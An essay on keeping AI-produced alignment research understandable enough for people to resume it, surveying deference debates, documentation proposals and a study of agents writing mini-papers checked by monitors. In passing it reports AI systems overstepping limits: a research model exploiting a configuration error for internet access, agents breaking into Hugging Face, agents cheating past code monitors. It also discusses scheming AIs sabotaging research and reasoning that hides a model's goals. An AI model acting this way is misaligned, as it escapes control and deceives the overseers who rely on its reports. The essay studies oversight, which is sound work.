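# Keeping AI-produced alignment research understandable enough for people to resume it

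## What does it mean for people to resume alignment research that AI systems have been doing?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Much of it is ordinary experimental work. A researcher trains a language model in a new way, measures whether the model lies or breaks rules less often, and tries to find out why. For most of the history of AI, people did every step.

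An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent (a model that runs code and uses other software over many steps) that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human direction. Anthropic published a first demonstration in April 2026. Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for wanting such systems in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Building very capable AI safely may take an enormous amount of work, and human researchers are few and work slowly. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, the safety work will fall behind.

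The more research AI systems do, the stronger the pull towards deference, which means relying on an AI system's judgement in research or safety decisions without checking each result. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean that people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. He thinks a lot is possible short of that. For example, an automated process could run ahead while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they see a problem. This may be a sensible way to supervise, but it probably prepares people poorly to take over the research, because they seldom do it themselves. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short blog post on the same risk, warns that a handover might look fine at first and breed complacency, since people already miss errors in model outputs. This worry is plausible but largely unmeasured. The post's author had planned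 to test it by giving safety researchers faulty AI output without warning and counting the flaws they caught, but now thinks the plan mostly does not work in its current form.

People resume a line of research when they take it over after the AI's developer has withdrawn the AI that conducted it. They work from the surviving record: the papers, code, data, logs, and notes on failures and decisions.

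### How much research work AI already does

The figures on this from Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, are all self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure.

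Neither percentage measures how much faster research has become, and Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI assistance had made its internal AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI counts agent labour in eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a later count of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that the list-price value of this usage has lately doubled about once a month.

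Success rates are more informative than hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also vary widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves trained models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

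None of these figures covers only alignment research. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers, who credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's recent flagship models, and AI with helping to carry them out. So if the agents became unavailable, people would mostly know what they had been trying to do, but they might be much less sure how the agents had done it.

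The signs of this are anecdotal. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell. OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents have removed a bottleneck, which seems right. It also means that a research team without its agents would find fewer colleagues who are used to helping with technical problems.

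### Why a developer would withdraw an AI

The most worrying reason for people to take over is suspicion that the AI is misaligned. Carlsmith discusses "scheming" AIs, which pursue power in problematic ways and might sabotage their research or hold back good research they could have done. People who inherit a suspect AI's work have to question whether the record of that work is truthful.

An AI can also fail without any hostile aim, for example by building a year of experiments on a broken measurement. In that case the logs are probably truthful and people can still question the AI. Those resuming the work need to find where the error entered and which later results depend on it.

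The AI may also be unavailable because of a security breach, a change in the law or a pause in development. Its research may be sound and the record truthful, but the record must also contain enough for people to continue without the AI. That is less likely after an abrupt withdrawal, which leaves no time for a final write-up.

OpenAI's suspension of September 2026 mixed suspicion with unavailability. One of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at 20 September. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates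 the incident to 2 September, possibly a misprint.)

AI agents kept working during the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of its restricted environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. The press coverage is about security and does not describe what happened to alignment experiments that relied on the suspended models.

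An earlier round of restrictions is better documented. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It reviewed each workload before letting it resume, and prioritized moving safety and alignment work into secured environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

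On 7 August the company tightened the rules for Astra. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers switching to models they could still use. The data cover computing for reinforcement learning (training by reward). They show that most of the computing power stayed in use, but not whether any particular alignment project survived the switch.

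Still, a laboratory that loses one model will probably switch to another before it asks people to carry on alone. People have to resume the work when the laboratory can't switch, for instance because the suspicion extends to every model of similar ability, or because a law or a pause covers all of them.

Researchers expect that losing AI agents for a long time would hurt their work. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many teams would rather work with far fewer people than without the agents. Teams can wait out an 11-day pause, but probably not a three-month one.

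In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control and that longer interruptions were under discussion, including halting the training of more advanced versions. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays the Axios story, says that neither company has announced such a decision for its whole next generation. Anthropic confirmed that it had delayed one stage of training to strengthen security.

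### Checking, reproducing and continuing

"Resuming" research can mean quite different amounts of work, which a fictional case can help separate. Suppose an AI agent doing alignment research has spent six weeks on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. It has found that it can reduce sycophancy by training the model further on conversations in which a user confidently states something false and the assistant politely corrects it, mixed in a fixed proportion with ordinary conversations. On a test of 1,000 questions, sycophantic answers fall from 31% to 9%. Then the developer withdraws the agent, and three people inherit its files.

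Checking means confirming the result, which doesn't require understanding why the method works. The team reruns the test on the model the agent trained. It reads a sample of answers by hand, because a scoring program that counts rude answers as honest could also produce the 9%. It searches the training conversations for leaked test questions. It also needs to know how many variants the agent tried, since luck may explain much of the best result from 200 noisy runs.

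Reproducing means obtaining the result again from the record, starting from the original model. Suppose the team's own run ends at 17%. This could be chance, or the agent may have deleted 400 confusing conversations halfway through, with the deletion mentioned only in its process trace, the full log of its steps, messages and tool calls. Other AI systems could help a lot here, provided the developer has one it trusts. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can replicate a published paper's results when given the code and data behind it. According to Anthropic, success rates on the test rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

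Continuing means choosing and carrying out the next step. A year later the developer has a new model, and applying the method unchanged makes the model contradict users who are right. The team has to decide whether to change the mixture, rewrite the conversations or drop the approach. Rerunning the old code isn't enough to decide this. The team also needs to understand the thinking behind the method, and part of that may be tacit knowledge, the know-how that guides skilled work but hasn't been fully written down.

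| Grade of resumption | What the team needs from the record |
|---|---|
| Checking | The exact claim, the trained model, the test and its scoring code, the raw answers, a count of the variants tried |
| Reproducing | All of that, plus the original model, training code and data, settings and software versions, any steps taken by hand, the spread across repeated runs |
| Continuing | All of that, plus the reasons for the main choices, the failed attempts, rival explanations and the evidence on each, known limits, ideas not yet tried |

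For now, continuing is also where people are strongest relative to AI. Anthropic describes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends as areas of human advantage. That advantage may be shrinking. The company took 129 moments in which one of its researchers had sent an investigation off course, and asked Claude models for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The sample favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, but the rise is still informative because this bias applies to both models. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the November survey believed that people were still better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not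 at all confident that this would last. People who choose a project's direction can remember their reasons, but once agents choose it, those reasons may exist only in the files.

### Legibility, interpretability and monitoring

Legibility is how well a competent person can follow, from the written record, what the researcher did and why. Anthropic includes a similar requirement in its definition of good code, which must work and must also be something another engineer can understand and build on. Its staff don't fully agree on how well Claude's code meets that second requirement, though many judged it worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026.

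Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, the numbers inside it that produce its behaviour. It is about the model that did the research, whereas legibility is about the research itself. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Neither interpretability nor legibility guarantees the other. A mathematician can verify a clear proof from a model whose internal workings nobody understands. And the three people could have a perfect account of the sycophancy agent's motives and still not know which variants had failed.

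Monitoring is closer to legibility and easier to confuse with it. OpenAI's system inspects a model's activity as it works and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine tool actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, Help Net Security reports. A monitor has to establish whether an agent is breaking a rule now, while a team resuming the work has to find, perhaps a year later, the few decisions among many thousands of logged steps that shaped the result. Both can use the same process trace, and a misleading trace hampers both. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motivations or goals.

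Whether a developer should insist on legible research depends on two things that are hard to know in advance. The first is the legibility tax, the performance or speed lost by requiring that people can understand the work. Anthropic already expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and requiring them to understand the research too would slow review further. The second is whether records preserve enough understanding to justify that loss. A record that supports only checking and reproducing would let the three people defend the old result, but they would need to be able to continue the research to make the next model less sycophantic.

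## Who asks that AI research stay understandable to people, and who objects?

Some people who want AI research to stay understandable want developers to keep control of the systems they build. Others value scientific understanding for its own sake, or worry that good discoveries will go unused because nobody can make sense of them. Most of them aren't mainly concerned with whether people could resume the work. Meeting any of these aims would help a team that had to take over from a withdrawn AI, but some would help more than others, because each calls for a different record. The main objection comes from researchers who expect AI to become so much faster than people that developers won't be able to wait for anyone to understand the work.

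### What people would have to understand

In 2024, a group of international scientists that included winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, proposed a red line that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. This left open what counts as meaningful approval, since a person who can't follow a training run can still sign off on it. A brief April 2025 paper on autonomous AI development responded with four minimum safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate the work. One is that frontier developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their systems, test them and establish that they are safe, even as they automate these processes.

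The recommendation is about oversight. It applies only to the developer, so it could be met even if the rest of the scientific community knew nothing. It also covers only the details that bear on safety. In the sycophancy example, someone at the company would presumably have to know that the agent had deleted 400 confusing training conversations, because this changed what the model learned from, but nobody would have to know about every variant the agent tried and dropped. The wording also doesn't distinguish thorough understanding from a shallower kind. Still, the recommendation would help people after a sudden withdrawal, since they would already know the main details and wouldn't have to search the logs for them.

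Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask for much more, and of science as a whole. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", in service of human ends and values. "Collective" means that no single person has to grasp everything, as long as people can together check and contest it. "Durable" means that researchers pass this ability on to the next generation, which they can't do just by keeping an archive.

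From this they derive a two-part test. Researchers should hand a task to AI only if scientists as a community could still explain, defend and challenge the results on their own, and would keep the skills to do so. Accountable people should also keep judging which questions matter and what the findings mean.

The requirement that people keep their skills matters most for resuming research. Heidari and Mohseni call this capability retention, meaning that the community can continue the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. Their example of the danger is an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. People who relied on it couldn't continue the work if they lost it. For AI-written mathematical proofs, Heidari and Mohseni want people to be able to reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems, which is close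 to reproducing and continuing an experiment.

Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking an AI for one, so Heidari and Mohseni would mostly test researchers rather than monitor their methods. In a job talk, an examination or a reply to reviewers, researchers have to answer for the work without AI help. Heidari discloses that the wording of their paper's two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes. By the paper's standard this is probably fine, provided that she and Mohseni can defend the wording themselves.

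In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Carter worries more about wasted discoveries than about lost skills. He begins with chess, where the strongest engines play moves that top players trust but can't fully explain. He thinks AI scientists may similarly produce results in concepts that don't map onto human ones and in forms suited to other AIs, and may produce so many that useful findings get lost. He wants new forums that store AI-generated findings so that people can question them, and AI systems built to explain discoveries rather than make them. He calls the resulting interface between human and AI science a "translation layer". He also wants tools to track how communities of AI scientists diverge from human ones. He says the response should not be to slow down, and he proposes no deadline or penalty.

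Carter argues that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, which would give everyone a practical reason to pay for translating them into terms people understand. That argument seems doubtful for alignment research. Even in medicine, as he notes, millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin although nobody fully understands how it works. An AI company could adopt the sycophancy method as soon as the test scores looked good. So wanting to use a result probably won't lead anyone to produce the explanation that people would need to continue the research.

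### Making the work open to audit

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distrusts safety claims because they are usually claims that something won't happen, and a model may hide the behaviour that researchers are testing for. Navaie doesn't think any set of tests can certify a general-purpose system as safe, and aims instead for evidence that outsiders can reconstruct and challenge.

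The proposal is a code of eight principles for alignment research. Under "radical transparency", researchers would preregister their hypotheses before running experiments, and release the code, data, evaluation software and model checkpoints (saved copies of the model) before publication. Under other principles, they would report failed experiments, keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim.

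The requirements increase with the stakes of the claim. Someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label conjecture, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that steers a research agenda needs a preregistration or analysis plan, full results and a replication package. If a team claims that its method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, someone independent has to try to reproduce or break the result. All eight principles apply to claims that a company uses to justify deployment. Researchers may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material, but a committee with named members has to publicly log the kind of material withheld and when it will reconsider.

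Much of this would help the three people who inherited the sycophancy project. A preregistered plan would record what the agent had expected to find, and full reporting would give them the failed variants. For claims that justify deployment, Navaie also wants tamper-evident logs of a project's main events, which ought to include the deletion of the 400 conversations. With these records, they would be well placed to check and reproduce the result. Continuing the project would be harder, because they would also need to know why the agent preferred one approach to another and which ideas it hadn't tried. The register of unknowns might contain some of this, since Navaie wants it to list assumptions and ways the method is likely to fail.

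Human researchers don't meet this standard now. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an organised attempt to break a result) of its central claim. Only one met the criterion for transparency, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, but the 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from zero to 27.8%, so the practice is probably uncommon. A separate audit of eight influential papers is harder to interpret. In the text, independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in the accompanying table, three of the four groups averaged 0.75 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

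Navaie can't impose the code, and acknowledges that a laboratory that adopted it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie suggests that conferences and journals could reject safety papers that lack the required evidence, and that funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. A lottery would select some claims for independent verification, to discourage compliance in name only. But the threat of rejection would have little effect on a company that never planned to publish, and many of an agent's internal experiments may never reach a journal.

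Regulators can reach companies that journals can't, but existing rules seem to leave much of this out. Navaie compares the code with the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU's provisions for general-purpose AI. The EU provisions closest to the code cover technical documentation, test results, the design and development process, and information for companies that build on a model. Navaie argues that an organisation could comply fully with all three frameworks and still produce research that scores poorly under the code. The frameworks deal with organisations, deployed systems or reports on models, while the code deals with individual research claims.

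The comparison only matches topics, and Navaie warns that it doesn't establish compliance with any law or standard. But it suggests a likely gap for people resuming research. A company could document a finished model well enough for a regulator or customer without recording unsuccessful experiments or why it stopped pursuing them. Company policy could go further, because a developer can require records of internal work that never reaches a journal or regulator.

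### When results arrive faster than people can understand them

Heidari and Mohseni allow people to use results that nobody understands yet, since understanding can come after the experiment, unlike preregistration. Under their proposal, a finding is "verified" once researchers have checked it by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof, and "understood" once people can also explain, defend and contest it. Authors would label AI-found results as verified or understood, and would disclose when an argument relies on a result that nobody understands. Funders would pay researchers to explain such results, starting with those whose failure would do serious harm or on which many other findings depend. The sycophancy method would be a high priority if the company planned to train every later model with it.

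In an emergency, researchers could put off understanding the results, but only if the stakes were exceptional and the people affected or their representatives agreed through a democratic process. Researchers would have to disclose the decision and give priority to explaining those results later. People would still decide which questions matter and what the results mean. A race to align very capable AI could easily have exceptional stakes, but it's hard to imagine a company holding a democratic process during one.

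One objection is that science has always lost understanding. Most physicists couldn't derive the physics behind their own instruments, and hardly anyone still does statistical calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding is a matter of degree, and that a practice should be judged by whether it moves the community towards or away from it.

They also see two differences from the past. When a scientist stopped doing a task, a specialist, toolmaker or someone else usually still understood it, but AI can take over a task without anyone still understanding it. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can do the checking and criticism that people would otherwise use to catch its errors. Their example is the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could survey. Mathematicians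 came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program, whereas an AI-written proof may have no strategy that anyone understands.

This explains well how AI could cause a loss that earlier tools didn't. It is less helpful to a developer deciding how much loss to accept, because much ordinary automation also takes a team partway toward that loss. The paper leaves each field to decide how large a gap to tolerate between verified and understood findings.

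| Proposal | Who must be able to do what | When | If they can't | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 safeguards | Developers understand the safety-critical details of training, testing and safety assurance | Once agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development | The recommendation names no consequence | Oversight |
| Navaie | Independent reviewers reconstruct and challenge safety claims | Plans before the experiment, code and data before publication | Journals reject the paper, if they adopt the code | Oversight |
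| Heidari and Mohseni | The scientific community explains, defends and contests results, and keeps its skills | Before delegating a task, or later for results already in use | Authors label the result as verified but not understood | Scientific understanding, with some attention to resumption |
| Carter | Researchers and institutions interpret AI findings well enough to use them | No deadline | No penalty | Use of discoveries |

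### The case for deference

Ryan Greenblatt takes an opposing view in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), arguing that as AI systems improve, people who avoid deferring to them will be at a growing disadvantage on more and more decisions. AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. Before a handover, the work is slowed by people's need to understand and verify it. Once the AIs no longer have to wait for people, he expects a great deal of progress in a short time.

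Better notes may not remove this bottleneck. Greenblatt thinks the relevant people could need years, or at least many months, to verify several years' worth of messy conceptual reasoning, because checking it is not much easier than doing it. He pictures thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI instances working in parallel for months at perhaps 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to a decade or two of human time. People could step in occasionally but would probably have little context.

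The result is nearly total deference to AIs. They would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside threats such as rival AI projects, and make strategic decisions. People would keep the ability to modify the AIs or shut them down, and would decide long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* makes the related argument that a hypothetical developer only has to build an autonomous AI researcher that finishes the job as well as people would have. That AI could then advance both capabilities and safety much faster without human involvement. One condition is that the AI agents are at least as trustworthy as human developers together with the institutions that keep those developers in check.

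Greenblatt has serious reservations about near-total deference. He is mainly planning for a situation where developers are rushed, and says that deferring then poses "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be highly preferable. If nobody can get that time, he thinks full deference is probably the best strategy available, though he doesn't argue for this in the post. He also allows for partial deference, where a developer trusts AIs on some tasks and checks them on others, or where people keep making the strategic choices until later AIs are good enough to take over.

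He tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks successfully at above 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month of lead time. But getting that good start is most of the problem. The AIs must not be scheming, which he mostly treats as a separate issue, and they must do good work on questions where people can't check the answers. So the 90% figure is little guide to how likely deference is to go well overall.

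### What each side has to assume

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate and efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so Greenblatt's point about competitiveness doesn't refute them. But it does raise doubts about their remedy. They concede that scientific norms don't bind AI companies as they bind researchers, and a company in a race has little reason to spend resources on understanding it can do without.

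The disagreement depends more on trust. Heidari and Mohseni don't assume that AI shares human aims, and they want people to understand enough to check it until someone can independently confirm that it is reliable and aligned. Greenblatt also wants good evidence of this before a handover, although if too little time were left, he would consider deferring even to AIs that are probably scheming. He wants developers to build some understanding of what is going on, and ideally to know why each alignment method works. His position is therefore fairly close to the April 2025 paper's until the handover, but they differ on what happens afterwards, when AIs are aligning their own successors and people no longer follow the details.

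Heidari and Mohseni accept that the practical case for human checks would weaken if someone solved alignment and could verify the solution. They would still object to near-total deference, because they value understanding for its own sake and think a society can't govern itself through things it doesn't understand. Greenblatt's plan leaves the largest decisions about values with people, but those people might be relying on research they couldn't follow. Whether this is acceptable is a moral and political question, so more evidence about the reliability of AI won't settle it.

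The case for preparing people to resume research needs fewer assumptions. It assumes only that there is a realistic chance a developer will withdraw its AI and be unable to switch to another, and that the records will be good enough for people to carry on. It doesn't assume that people are better researchers than AI or that understanding is valuable in itself. The case fails if the research is beyond people however well the AI documents it, or if a long slowdown would be more dangerous than continuing with an AI that nobody fully trusts.

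Greenblatt himself leaves room for people to resume the research. He wants the AIs to keep reassessing how well deference is going, and to halt it and bring people back into the loop if that seems better than the alternatives. He also says he might be happy with a pause of several decades in which people work on alignment, though he thinks this is probably harder to achieve. In either case, people would need usable records of the research. He expects halting to be the worse option when nobody can slow down and the AIs are better than people at fixing the problem. He may also be right that people would have too little context by then. If so, the best time to build up these records is during partial deference, when people still do some of the research and can ask the AI about whatever they don't understand.

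## What does a documentation requirement look like in practice?

A legibility requirement is a rule that AI-produced research may proceed, or counts as finished, only if people can follow its documentation. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide what the AI must record, when, and who checks it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made these decisions for a study in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published in August. Their AI agents had to write a short paper about each training method before they could try it. (The blog version has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

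### How the agents worked

The study covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. They gave the agents three to five benchmarks to improve on and kept another hidden.

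Four "librarian" agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Each entry briefly described a published method, including its training objective, the settings needed to replicate it, and when it was likely to help.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the top one. Once automated monitors approved the method, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored it. The agent posted the result and a copy of the code to a forum, where the other four could build on it. The rounds continued until scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

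The evaluator scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. It took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

Each round was a fresh session, so an agent knew about its own earlier rounds only from the forum and a memory file listing what it had tried and how it had scored. In a sense, the agents were constantly resuming research from written records. This is much easier than handing the notes to a person, because the reader was always another session of the model that had written them.

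The shared records seem to have helped the agents themselves. On sycophancy, the best method closed 23.3% of the gap when agents had the forum and 17.1% when they didn't. But Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once for this comparison, and when they repeated a condition, the results varied by more than this difference.

### The mini-paper rule

The agents produced far more methods than anyone could inspect by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore wanted each method documented well enough for a person to understand it, and potentially to verify it or develop it further. Each "mini-paper" had to contain:

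- a descriptive title
- a neutral abstract that claims no outcome
- a motivation, covering why the failure arises and why this method should fix it
- related work, with at least five references
- the method, including the training objective written as an equation
- the data, and how the agent would build or generate it
- the training setup, such as the base model and settings
- declarations about any outside models used, and that no benchmark data was used

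The mini-paper contains no results because the agent writes it before training. The system posts the text unchanged alongside the score, so the agent can't invent a better rationale after seeing how the method did. This is close to the preregistration that Navaie wants from human researchers, but it's weaker in one respect because the agent doesn't predict how well the method will do. A later reader can see why the agent expected an improvement but not whether the size of the improvement was a surprise.

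One monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or on answers from a stronger model. Another compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval covered only the exact version reviewed, and the evaluator scored only approved code, so an agent had to document each version before it could be scored.

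This requirement would have helped the three people who inherited the fictional sycophancy project. Deleting the 400 conversations changed the training data, so if the monitor had detected the deletion, the agent would have had to describe it in the mini-paper.

The rule covers less of what happens before and after the write-up. Each agent ranked several candidates, but its mini-paper doesn't have to list the ones it didn't choose. The agent also doesn't have to explain afterward why the method did well or badly. Some of that reasoning is presumably in the session logs, where people would have to search for it.

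### What a newcomer could do with a mini-paper

Chen and colleagues give an abridged example for sycophancy, "Counterfactual-rebuttal DPO". Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely relative to the other. In this example, the model answers a question, and a template adds a user's objection, such as "Are you sure? I think it is ...". The same model then writes two replies under contrasting instructions, one that sticks to its answer and one that gives in. Training favours the reply that sticks to the answer.

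The mini-paper gives the training objective, which for each pair is to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the objection, $y_w$ is the reply in which the model keeps its position, and $y_l$ is the reply in which it gives in. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a reply during training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model assigns. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how much the difference counts. Before training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the loss falls to 0.626.

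The agent also explains why it chose pairs. Good transcripts alone give the model examples to copy but don't train it against caving, so it may cave again on new questions.

Judging by the length of the recipe, I'd guess that a newcomer who has trained language models could explain this method to a colleague and build a version of it in a day or two.

 

Reproducing the agent's exact run would be harder, because the printed version omits the name of the question set, the number of questions the agent used, and the wording of the two sets of instructions. The full mini-paper and the code probably include most of these details, since the monitor is supposed to reject such omissions.

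A careful newcomer might also notice that the abstract describes the preferred reply as consistent with the evidence, but the printed data section includes no check that the model's first answer was right. A model with two billion parameters makes many mistakes, so this training could teach it to defend them. The three people had a similar problem when their method made a new model contradict users who were right. The format is useful because it lets a reader find such a problem in the write-up. But the newcomer couldn't tell from the example whether the agent had considered the problem and dismissed it, or never noticed it.

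The winning mini-paper on deception is much more specific. Its method trains the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, which should stop it from contradicting everything it reads. The agent gives the learning rate, the random seed and the size of each list of facts, such as 16 capitals and 10 chemical symbols. It refers readers to constants in the code for the exact mix of examples.

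The mini-paper's numbered list of example types jumps from 4 to 4c. This looks like a leftover from an earlier version, but the mini-paper doesn't describe any earlier versions. A newcomer could understand and rerun the final method, but would have to piece together from the forum how the agent got there.

Chen and colleagues report no test of whether people can use these records, in either the main text or the appendices, and no run without the mini-paper rule. They did try removing the forum, the web and the literature survey, restricting the training methods and data, and requiring novel ideas. So no one has measured how much the mini-papers help people understand the work, how long they take to read, or whether writing them held the agents back.

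The 28 human safety researchers in the study proposed their own methods, and a second expert checked each proposal for clarity and completeness. Chen and colleagues don't describe a similar human check on what the agents wrote.

### What the records revealed

Across all runs, the agents wrote up 1,601 methods. Because the mini-papers share a format, Chen and colleagues could analyse them together. They found that agents working on the same failure mostly converged on one technique. On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself, building on a published approach from 2023. The printed sycophancy example therefore looks unusual, although Chen and colleagues call it representative. On power seeking, 95% of methods used preference optimization, the family that includes DPO. On two failures, though, the agents switched technique when another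 worked better.

Methods also became more complex over a run on all ten failures. Claude Sonnet 5 graded each method's complexity from 1 (a single standard training step) to 100 (many interacting parts spread over several stages). Later methods scored higher too, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

The method at the top of the leaderboard is probably also one of the hardest for someone taking over the work to understand. On average, scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run, so a team short of time might do better to start with a good early method and then check which later additions are worth keeping.

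A team that knows which methods the agents converged on can also see which ones they neglected. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. For power seeking, the winning method was much safer in simulated conversations than the winner from the usual runs, but for sycophancy it was worse. Neglected methods are therefore sometimes worth trying, but a team would have to classify hundreds of mini-papers to identify them.

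The methods themselves worked fairly well. By the figures Chen and colleagues give with the blog version, the share of the gap that the winners closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The agents also beat the best human idea on all seven failures where the researchers submitted one. That comparison favours the agents, because each agent score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. The researchers had at most eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

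The blog version says the methods preserved general capability, while the preprint says they "largely" did. The preprint's wording is better supported. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the check meant to catch such losses would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 points.

The study also covers only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and I think the documentation rule depends on this restriction more than it first appears.

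Each method is a self-contained program, so a monitor can compare the write-up with the code line by line. A conceptual argument about how future models might behave can't be checked this way because it has no code. Even with code to check, the monitors missed some cheating, which a later scan found in 2.4% of methods.

### Recording everything

A mini-paper describes one attempt, but in *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) want agents to keep a running account of a whole project. Their guide, published in March, covers machine learning and mathematics rather than alignment. It includes instructions that turn ordinary coding agents into research assistants that can work for hours or days with occasional checks by a researcher.

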